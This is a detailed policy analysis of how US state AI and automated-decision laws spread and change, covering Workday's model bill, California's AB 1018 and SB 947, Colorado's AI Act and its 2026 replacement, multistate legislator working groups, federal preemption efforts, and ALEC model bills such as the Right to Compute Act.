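Workday welcomed Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 in February 2024 but withdrew its endorsement later that year. Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reports that the company moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes that legislators had already made. Morse said, "This is not an outcome we welcome." By mid-August the bill covered a long list of decisions, including those on utilities, parole, adoption and voting. Workday had helped to shape the first version but had no control over the amendments, so it could only withdraw its support and hope that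 legislators would want it back.

The next bill, AB 1018, had different backers. California allows outside groups to officially sponsor bills, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists two sponsors, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action. The bill kept impact assessments and added rights to correct and appeal automated decisions. It would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when they used automated systems for important decisions, such as those on jobs, apartment leases and school admissions.

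The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees then approved it. LAist reported that Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026 in the last hours of that year's session to allow further talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to technology companies' concerns.

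Legislators amended the bill again on 21 August 2026, adding an exemption tied to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and made more changes a week later. On 30 August it was ready for a final Senate vote, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018*, but the session ended the next day without the Senate passing it. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, now lists it as dead in its *Bill Tracker*.

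### The Lawyers' Committee's alternative

The Lawyers' Committee released its Online Civil Rights Act while Workday was promoting its own draft. Senator Edward Markey introduced the federal version, the AI Civil Rights Act, in September 2024 as S. 5152, which left out the model's title on data security. The Act differs from Workday's draft on the two points that critics attacked most. Independent auditors would have to evaluate systems that pose a risk of harm before and after companies deploy them, and people could sue over violations.

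Congress did not pass the Act, and no state has enacted the Lawyers' Committee's text in full. Pham and colleagues found bills resembling each of the two drafts in Illinois, New York and Washington, so legislators there had competing models for regulating the same tools.

The Lawyers' Committee's text may have failed partly because it would require so much at once. A sponsor has to win over opponents of audits, opponents of private lawsuits and every industry that makes consequential decisions. But Workday's draft would have required much less and didn't pass either, so strict terms can't be the whole explanation. AB 1018 failed even after its backers had accepted several rounds of amendments. Both drafts and AB 1018 covered many industries, so each had a wide range of possible opponents.

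### Union bills on AI at work

Unions have mostly pursued bills limited to the workplace. CDT (2024) distinguished bills on automated employment decisions alone from those that also cover electronic monitoring of workers, and from general bills on AI fairness. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, wants legislation on both employment decisions and monitoring. CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* lists criteria and example bills but does not include a complete bill for legislators to introduce. The criteria include bias testing, human review on request, a union right to evaluate systems independently, and a ban on using the systems to identify or punish union organisers.

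The same document warns activists about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states, citing a CDT presentation from October 2024. The list adds Colorado, Georgia, Oklahoma, Virginia and Vermont to The Record's six. It probably uses a looser standard than shared wording, since it does not say how much text a bill must share with the draft. CWA also lists Colorado's law as an example of pro-worker legislation, which suggests that people who agree on the aims can still disagree about which bills count as Workday's.

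CWA refers its activists to a "menu" of model legislation from a committee of unions in the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. In August 2025, an AFL-CIO task force was planning model bills based on recent laws and proposals in states such as California and Massachusetts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Here, unions collect wording from state bills and offer it to legislators elsewhere.

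The unions' clearest success so far is a California law, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. An earlier version, SB 7, passed in 2025 and covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal, but Newsom vetoed it. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools, and to a limit on employers' use of customer ratings. For 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney removed the limit on ratings and the requirements to notify workers before using a system and to tell job applicants about it.

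SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss a worker. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate its output, and the worker must receive a notice afterwards. In the version that the Assembly committee analysed in June, the reviewer had to investigate independently, and an employer who could not corroborate the output could not use it against the worker.

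Workday also treated human judgment as the main safeguard, but under its draft, a tool could be exempt from the law if a human was in control. SB 947 instead requires the employer to provide human review and sets conditions for it. Those conditions don't guarantee a careful review, but they give a worker or an inspector something specific to check.

SB 947 does little for the 500 applicants in the earlier example. Its strongest protections concern discipline and dismissal, and the June text defined a worker as an employee or independent contractor, so the ranking tool could reject 475 people without notifying them. Workers also cannot enforce the law through private lawsuits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), which reports that only one of the year's AI and privacy bills, on chatbots and children, created a new right to sue.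 The unions' law shares one of the limits that critics had found in Workday's draft.

The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 947, saying that its broad definitions and undefined standards would make compliance difficult. According to Senator McNerney's office, the Assembly passed the bill 53–14 and the Senate gave it final approval 28–10. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. He also signed AB 1883, on workplace surveillance, which Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts as another win for workers.

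Political timing may have helped SB 947. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven of them. This doesn't show that he signed SB 947 for that reason, since the bill's author had also removed provisions he had criticised. But a sponsor in another state could copy the text without having the same influence over a governor.

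New Jersey unions are campaigning for a broader workplace bill, the Fair AI Regulations Act (S-4075 and A-4981). It would restrict off-duty surveillance through software on workers' devices and prohibit AI discrimination in hiring and firing, according to the campaign's website (FAIR Act NJ, 2026). *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign* (Pizarro, 2026) reports that the state AFL-CIO launched the campaign in September 2026. The bill had not passed by then. Because it covers hiring, it could apply to tools like the one in the example, which California's law mostly does not regulate.

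## The Colorado AI Act: spread through a legislators' working group, then repeal

The Colorado AI Act, the first broad state law on automated decisions, came from legislators rather than from Workday or the unions. Senator Robert Rodriguez of Colorado modelled it on a bill by Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, with whom he had led a working group of legislators from many states. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024, and legislators in Virginia and Texas took up similar bills. The Act never took effect. Colorado postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before companies would have had to comply.

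### The working group

Maroney had seen many states copy Connecticut's privacy law, and he tried the same approach with AI. Axios reported in October 2023 that about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks to write a template bill, with common definitions and broad limits on AI that any state could adapt. Software companies also had reason to want a shared template. Matt Lenz of BSA, a software trade association, told Axios that 50 different standards would make things very difficult.

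By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the think tank that convened it. A bipartisan steering committee chose the topics. Maroney chaired the committee, which included Rodriguez, Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. Outside experts could join some sessions, while others were only for lawmakers and their staff.

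The group's membership figure is a poor guide to how many legislators backed any particular text. When the group published an open letter through IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed it. They agreed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people should know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that humans should be able to oversee important systems. These principles were broad enough that either a strict or a weak bill could satisfy them. The signatories planned to release draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025, but said that a model bill from some members did not imply endorsement by the rest.

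Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California and Clyde Shavers of Washington, who had both worked with Workday on bills, also signed. A legislator could therefore draw on both a company's draft and the group's work, which makes it harder to tell where a given phrase came from.

### From Connecticut to Colorado

The link between Maroney's bill and Colorado's is unusually well documented. Maroney's Senate Bill 2 was already before the Connecticut legislature when Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 in April 2024. According to MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill*, the Colorado bill mirrors the language of Connecticut's. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports in *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) that the two senators worked closely on the drafting.

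Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 on 24 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Connecticut Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence (SB 2) including Testing Requirements*, but the bill died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. Colorado's legislature passed its copy of the bill, SB 24-205, on 8 May, the last day of its session. Legislators there had considered it for about a month, and they had no results from elsewhere to learn from because no state had enacted anything like it.

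Polis signed the act but wrote that it created a "complex compliance regime" and worried that it would drive innovators out of the state. He urged Congress to pass a national law that would override state ones.

### What the Act required

Connecticut's bill regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*. Colorado's bill kept this test.

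The central duty was one of care. Starting in July 2025, the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) bill required each developer to "use reasonable care to protect consumers." Under this standard, which comes from American negligence law, a company must do what a sensible company would do in the circumstances. Because that leaves companies unsure how much care is enough, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) bill added a rebuttable presumption. A developer that took listed steps, such as giving deployers the required documents, would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise.

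The duty concerned "algorithmic discrimination", a term Colorado redefined before the final vote. The Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which replaced the whole text of the bill, covered any condition in which a system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful differential treatment or impact. The enacted version, shown in BSA's marked-up copy of the Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), requires that the use of the system result in such treatment or impact. Because the definition includes "impact", it can cover a tool that disadvantages older applicants, for example, even if nobody intended it to.

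The Act also required developers to give deployers information on training data, known limits and how they had tested for discrimination. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), a clause-by-clause comparison of several states' bills, shows that deployers needed this information to complete their own impact assessments. Deployers also had to manage risks, post a public statement about their systems and notify people before a decision. Like Workday's draft, the Act relied on companies to assess themselves and gave individuals no right to sue, but it also held companies accountable for taking enough care, which the draft did not.

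### Wording from the EU AI Act

Colorado's Act was "modeled on the EU's risk-graded AI framework", though with a narrower idea of risk, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Both laws use the term "high-risk" and set separate duties for those who build a system and those who use it. These similarities could reflect only shared ideas, but the exemptions are stronger evidence of copying.

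Article 6 of the EU AI Act lists four kinds of limited task that can take a system out of the high-risk category. Virginia's House Bill 747 lists the same four in the same order and almost the same words. The bill dates from February 2024, when the EU had settled its text but not formally adopted it. The Colorado AI Act kept two of the four.

| Task that can exempt a system | EU AI Act | Virginia HB 747 (2024) | Colorado AI Act (2024) |
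|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preparing for an assessment | Yes | Yes | No |

Two drafters would be very unlikely to come up with the phrase "deviations from prior decision-making patterns" independently. The EU denies these exemptions to any system that profiles people, but neither state's definition includes that limit.

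Connecticut borrowed from Europe too. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2025), Maroney's second attempt, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", two phrases that are also in the European definition.

Colorado borrowed only part of the European system. The EU requires many high-risk products to pass a conformity assessment before sale, whereas Colorado relied on a duty of care and enforcement afterwards. Virginia's bill combined Europe's exemptions with a test that covered only systems meant to make consequential decisions on their own or to be "a controlling factor" in them. That phrase was also key to Workday's draft, and neither text defined it.

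### Virginia's veto and Texas's rewrite

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in 2025. National Law Review's *States Shifting Focus on AI and Automated Decision-Making* (2025) traces it to both the Colorado Act and a model bill from the working group. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094 in March. He called its framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and wrote that it "puts an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" that lack large compliance departments.

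Connecticut's drafters had foreseen part of this objection and included exceptions for some small businesses, but those exceptions were for deployers. A startup that builds hiring software is a developer, so the exceptions would not have helped the firms that Youngkin seemed most concerned about.

In Texas, Capriglione's first bill, HB 1709, was a comprehensive proposal that covered businesses. He replaced it with a narrower bill, HB 149, which shifted the focus from commercial to government uses of AI, and Texas enacted it in 2025. Texas had a seat on the working group's steering committee, but its law has little in common with Colorado's.

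Governors were the main obstacle in the other three states, Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia. Party doesn't explain this, since Lamont and Polis are Democrats and Youngkin is a Republican. The working group was built to get legislators to agree, and it largely worked, since the text passed at least one chamber in each of the three states. But the governors had not taken part, and they were the ones who would have to answer to companies threatening to leave.

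### The convener withdraws

The Future of Privacy Forum stopped supporting the group on 25 February 2025. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that opponents of state AI laws had made inaccurate claims about it, and that misperceptions about the group could harm the Forum's wider work. He said lawmakers set the agenda and the Forum was a neutral facilitator that did not try to import European-style regulation. More than 90% of the Forum's money came from the private sector, and its government grants did not pay for the group. Polonetsky also denied any role in the Texas bill, on which Capriglione had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

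In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published on 7 April, its Republican chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, asked whether federal grants under President Biden had influenced the Forum's work with states. He demanded records of the Forum's AI meetings since January 2024 and the names of staff who had worked with the working group. He also complained that the Forum would name only the members of the group's steering committee.

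Cruz described the Colorado, Virginia and Texas texts as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance", but only Colorado's was a law. Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's bill two weeks earlier, and Texas's was still pending. The letter includes no evidence that grant money paid for the group, though Cruz was asking for records that might have settled this. He had a stronger case in objecting that the Forum had changed the title of its press release about the grants. The release had originally presented them as advancing Biden's executive order on AI.

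None of this establishes who wrote the bills. The Forum commented on Connecticut's SB 2 in February 2024, and the group it convened produced a model that Virginia used. But a convener can shape a text without drafting any of it, by choosing experts and explaining options, and most of the meetings left no public record.

Princeton University opened a different kind of forum for state legislators that September. Kshirsagar (2025) describes it in *The State AI Policy Forum* as a neutral, invitation-only venue with a steering committee of legislators. Participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone. The forum is "focused on knowledge building rather than outcomes", so it does not set out to produce a shared bill. Legislators can meet there, as they did in Maroney's group, but that group had also given them a text to take back to their states.

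### Colorado's attempts to repair the Act

Soon after signing the Act, Polis set up a working group to revise it. BSA's marked-up copy, dated December 2024, was one of many industry proposals for changes.

Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, two of the Act's original sponsors, introduced a bill to amend it, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care and limited "algorithmic discrimination" to breaches of existing discrimination law. It would also have given companies a defence for inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100,000 consumers, and given the smallest firms until April 2029 to comply. The session ended nine days later and the bill did not pass. Legislators later delayed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

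In the failed bill, the sponsors offered to drop the Act's central duty a year before anyone challenged it in court.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. It argued that the Act would force developers to redesign their models' output to fit views that the state preferred, in breach of the First Amendment. The National Law Review lists three further grounds: due process, equal protection and the limits that the Constitution places on states' power to burden interstate commerce.

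The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the Act would require developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. According to the summary in Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department reasons that any system's output will differ somewhat between groups, and that a company that may be liable for those differences will adjust its system until they disappear, which means treating people differently because of their group.

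Colorado could have replied that the Act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact and that careful testing is not the same as a quota. No court ruled on either argument before the legislature acted.

Both sides instead agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act or investigating violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. It also covers any law replacing the Act in the same legislative session.

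Accounts of the terms differ. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline for xAI's request at 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the replacement. HR Dive (2026) reported that either new legislation or new rules could start the 28 days. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the passage that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes does not limit the promise to xAI, which matters to every other company that uses these systems in Colorado.

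### The replacement: SB 26-189

The legislature passed the replacement in less than two weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* dates the bill's first step to 1 May 2026, its passage to 12 May and Polis's signature to 14 May. Much of the content predated the bill. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* shows that the governor's group had already proposed similar rules on records and on notices about credit decisions. Rodriguez also sponsored the new law. He said of the first one, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

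The new law mostly swaps duties to prevent discrimination for duties to inform people.

| Subject | Colorado AI Act (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one | Those that "materially influence" a consequential decision |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to protect people from it | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
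| Internal controls | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Neither |
| Public statement | Required on the company's website | Not required |
| Discrimination the company discovers | Report to the attorney general | No report |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, data, limits and tests for discrimination | Uses, data categories, limits and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system, nature of the decision and contact details | That the company uses such a system, and how to learn more |
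| After an adverse decision | Ways to challenge it | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Contracts | No ban on shifting liability | Parties cannot shift liability for their own discrimination |

Lawyers disagree about whether the new law covers more or fewer systems. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it significantly narrower. Goodwin thinks the threshold may be lower, because an output now counts if it is more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor, while the old law required a "substantial" one. That change widens the law, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also narrows it by requiring that the output "affects the outcome" of the decision. Under the old Act, it was enough that the output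 could alter the outcome. The narrowing may matter little in practice, because the new definition gives ranking and scoring as examples of ways to affect an outcome.

The new law also drops the old exemptions for banks and credit unions, according to Goodwin, but most health-care providers and insurers still get special treatment. It excludes ordinary spreadsheets, which answers the complaint that broad definitions would cover a recruiter sorting applicants by experience.

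The law would apply to the employer in the earlier example, whose software ranks 500 applicants and whose recruiter reads only the top 25, because the ranking affects who gets the job. The employer could give its first notice by posting it prominently where people apply. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the decision and the software's part in it. This requirement would cover the 475 applicants whose applications nobody read, and probably the 24 in the top 25 who didn't get the job.

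An applicant whom the software ranked 400th could then ask the employer to correct a wrong employment date, but not the score itself, and could also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. These requirements are stricter than the casual check that critics feared under Workday's draft. But the right to a review exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer who has already filled the job may argue that rereading hundreds of applications doesn't meet that standard.

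Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing for bias anyway. In a discrimination suit, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other, so each has a reason to keep evidence that it took care. That incentive depends on people suing under older laws. The new notices could help, since applicants often don't know that software ranked them. The incentive is still weaker than a direct duty, because a company that expects few suits can skip the tests.

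The state has also committed few resources to the law. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The new rules and the start date

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The statute sets this date separately from its requirement that the attorney general adopt rules by then. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) incorrectly makes the effective date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

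The rules will decide, among other things, how easily a tool counts as materially influencing a decision. The attorney general published a draft on 11 August that, according to Byte Back (2026), extends duties to "midstream" developers and sets detailed standards for human review. The attorney general promised a revised draft by 23 September (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, 2026), but the revision is dated 6 October. A public hearing followed on 26 October, leaving about two months for the attorney general to finish the rules and for companies to apply them.

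Business groups wanted more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind the office later and gives no examples of what it means. At the same hearing, the consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's interests, asked for stronger rules.

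Mills (2026) reported on 8 October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that the lawsuit was still pending and enforcement was still suspended. If it remains suspended on 1 January, companies will have legal duties that the attorney general cannot yet enforce.

### Do other states copy the new version?

Colorado's replacement law is partly a copy of draft rules from California's privacy agency. Its definition begins with "a technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output". The California draft of July 2024 had almost the same opening, but with "personal information" instead of "personal data", the term in Colorado's own privacy law. California's final rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but apply only when a business uses the output to decide without human involvement, while Colorado's law also covers tools that guide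 or assist a human.

Connecticut's Senate had made a similar change before Colorado did. In April 2025, Maroney's second SB 2 still required developers and deployers to use reasonable care, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025). By mid-May, the Senate had amended the bill to emphasize disclosure, along with a chance to correct information and appeal, according to a second analysis from the office. Colorado adopted much the same combination a year later. The Connecticut House did not vote on the bill.

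Connecticut finally enacted an AI law, SB 5, in late May 2026. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment and take effect in October 2027. They require disclosure but no risk assessments and do not mention "algorithmic discrimination", as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out. Only the attorney general can enforce them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*.

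The definition in Connecticut's SB 5 includes both of Colorado's tests. As quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (2026), it covers output that is "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence" an employment decision. The two governors signed their laws within weeks of each other, so the overlap doesn't show which state borrowed from the other. Both could have used an earlier draft.

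SB 5 is the closest any state has come to the new Colorado model, but it leaves out housing, credit, insurance and health care. Morrison Foerster (2026) considered it an open question whether Colorado's approach would become the norm. Many legislatures had finished or nearly finished their 2026 sessions when Polis signed the law, so sponsors elsewhere can first readily copy it in the sessions that begin in January 2027. Sponsors who copy it then will again have to do so before anyone knows how it works.

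### Federal pressure on state laws

Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in 2025, when the House approved a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies. Besides the threat to broadband funds, his December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the administration issued a National AI Legislative Framework. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects both documents to the Colorado case. Congress has not enacted the framework, so it has no legal force against the states.

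Federal pressure probably affected the timing of Colorado's repeal more than its direction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the bill to replace the Act appeared a week after the Justice Department stepped in, and that the request to pause the case mentioned that legislators might change the law. But Polis had wanted changes since 2024, industry had lobbied for them throughout, and the sponsors had tried to drop the duty of care in April 2025. The Act's June start date would have forced a decision that spring even without a lawsuit.

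Lawsuits also have limits as a way to displace state law. The Justice Department's equal-protection argument challenged the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado has now removed. That argument is much weaker against a law that mainly requires notices and explanations, although companies can still object that the state is compelling them to speak.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A preemption statute would then need their agreement as well as Trump's signature, and they could ask for federal safeguards in return. In the meantime, the administration can continue its lawsuits and funding threats without a new vote in Congress.

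## ALEC's model bills for limiting AI regulation

Most of the model AI bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) limit what governments can do, whereas Workday's draft and the Colorado AI Act gave companies new duties. ALEC has more than 2,000 state legislators as members, according to *State AI Policy Toolkit*, its guide to the bills (Morabito, 2026). ALEC's *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026) puts membership at nearly a third of all state legislators, although 2,000 would be closer to a quarter.

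Companies, trade associations, foundations and think tanks also take part in ALEC. Its Private Enterprise Advisory Council lists advisers from the US Chamber of Commerce, the insurer State Farm, the internet trade association NetChoice and MultiState, the firm that tracks AI bills.

### How ALEC adopts a model bill

Only an elected official can introduce a draft model bill. ALEC sends it to one or more of its eleven task forces, where members hear from experts, debate the text and vote. A legislator and a private member co-chair each task force, and legislators and private members vote separately, as Education Week (2012) described. A draft must pass both votes, according to InfluenceWatch, so private members can block a draft but cannot adopt one alone. ALEC's all-legislator board makes the final decision. A model bill expires after ten years unless members renew it.

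The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, written by an advocacy group called the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, went through this process in 2025. The Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) reports that legislators and private members voted for it at ALEC's annual meeting in Indianapolis that July. According to ALEC, its technology and tax task forces approved the bill, and its board then finalised it along with 43 other models. The Alliance's announcement doesn't name the legislator who introduced the draft, so it doesn't show how much that person contributed.

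The Act forbids taxes that single out AI. A state could not tax computing power used for AI, charge more tax on an AI subscription than on comparable software, or tax income from AI differently from other digital income. It could still tax AI services at the same rate as similar products. As an example of what the Act should prevent, Morabito cites a 2023 New York bill that would have put a surcharge on corporations that replace workers with machines or AI.

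The Act would do less to stop such a tax than its wording suggests. One legislature generally cannot bind the next, so a later one could pass a new law imposing the tax. Cities and counties couldn't override the Act this way, but its statement about local taxes is in its findings, which are usually not binding. The Act's general ban might still cover local taxes.

After ALEC adopts a model bill, any ALEC legislator can fill in the local details and introduce it at home, where it goes through the usual committees and votes. Until 2013, ALEC's bylaws made its leaders in each state responsible for "working to ensure introduction of model legislation", according to KochDocs' *2007 ALEC Bylaws* (2019). Other groups also help circulate the models. For example, Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommends the tax act.

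Other legislators' associations use shared texts differently. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025) explains that NCSL's resolutions are messages to the federal government, while the Council of State Governments collects laws that a state has already enacted. The National Council of Insurance Legislators does write model acts. In July 2025 it introduced one that would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny an insurance claim, and it planned to discuss the draft at two more meetings before a committee vote.

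### The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act and Utah's law

ALEC's 2024 *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would create an AI policy office under the state's attorney general. The office would review the state's AI rules for barriers to remove and gaps where the law fails to prevent "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable harm". That standard would make it hard for the office to recommend rules against harms that have not yet happened.

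A second inventory would list the AI systems that state agencies use, along with each system's vendor, purpose and cost, and whether anyone has tested it for bias. *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes this inventory as a requirement. But under the model bill's text, each agency "may" compile one, so it is optional.

The office would also run a "Learning Laboratory", where companies could test products under temporary exemptions. A company testing software that renews prescriptions, for example, would sign an agreement with the office and the relevant agencies on the number of users, the area and the safeguards. The agreement could waive or modify particular rules, reduce fines, or give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty. All other laws would still apply. The company would have to report any consumer harm immediately,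 and the office could remove it from the programme at any time.

Each agreement could last up to 12 months, with one 12-month extension. But the Act would expire a year after enactment unless the legislature renewed it, which it could do for only one more year. Because the office must write rules before it can sign agreements, even the first 12-month agreement would outlast the Act unless the Act was renewed.

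Utah's SB 149 preceded ALEC's model bill. It already contained the office, the laboratory and the temporary exemptions when legislative staff approved it for filing on 25 January 2024 (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2024). Governor Spencer Cox signed it that March, and ALEC (2024) acknowledges that it "later inspired" the model.

Incorrect cross-references in ALEC's text also suggest that someone adapted it from an earlier draft. Its definitions place the laboratory in Section 4 and the exemption agreements in Section 6, but they are in Sections 6 and 8. Sections 4 and 5 contain the two inventories, which do not appear in the official summary of Utah's law. ALEC probably inserted them without updating the section numbers in the definitions.

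ALEC's model keeps the exemptions in Utah's law but leaves out most of the consumer protections that the law imposes on companies. Under the Utah Legislature's final text, anyone who uses generative AI in dealings covered by the state's consumer-protection laws must say so if the customer asks. Members of many licensed occupations must say so at the start of a conversation. Violations can bring fines of up to $2,500 each, and a business cannot defend itself by blaming the AI. ALEC praised these as "reasonable transparency requirements", but its model provides for consumer disclosures only by companies in the laboratory.

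Utah's office has since produced new rules and exemptions. It first studied AI in mental health, and its recommendations inspired a 2025 law on the subject, according to Morabito. Deseret News (2026) reports that the office also approved an agreement with a company exploring AI prescriptions for common medications. ALEC says it adopted its own model bill on AI in mental health in July 2026, with a transparency requirement, a liability standard and a voluntary "safe harbor" for responsible developers.

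### The Right to Compute Act and Montana's law

Montana's law also predates ALEC's model. Governor Greg Gianforte signed SB 212, sponsored by Senator Daniel Zolnikov, in April 2025. ALEC adopted its version on 11 August, according to James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. Morabito writes that Montana's law helped inspire the model. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* calls the law "nearly identical to model legislation drafted by" ALEC, which could wrongly suggest that Montana copied ALEC.

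ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* repeats all five of Montana's opening paragraphs, changing only the state's name. Its central test also matches Montana's word for word. But ALEC dropped a requirement in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) that anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure write a risk-management policy. Judging by the Montana bill's amended title, an earlier version would have required shutdown capabilities. ALEC's model still lists ensuring a risk-management policy as a valid reason for government action, although nothing in the model requires one.

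To define the AI systems covered by this duty, Montana borrowed some wording from laws that regulate AI. It used Colorado's "substantial factor" test and exempted the same four kinds of limited task as the EU AI Act. ALEC removed that definition along with the duty.

The law's main provision requires any government restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and networks. The requirement resembles strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights. Ordinary business regulation usually needs only a reasonable justification.

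Suppose a county bans new data centres for two years. A company that wants to build one could argue that the ban restricts lawful computing. The county would have to show a compelling interest, such as preventing a noise nuisance, and explain why a noise limit would not be enough. Neither Montana's law nor ALEC's model specifies who may sue or what a court may order, so the company would have to rely on the state's general rules for challenging government decisions.

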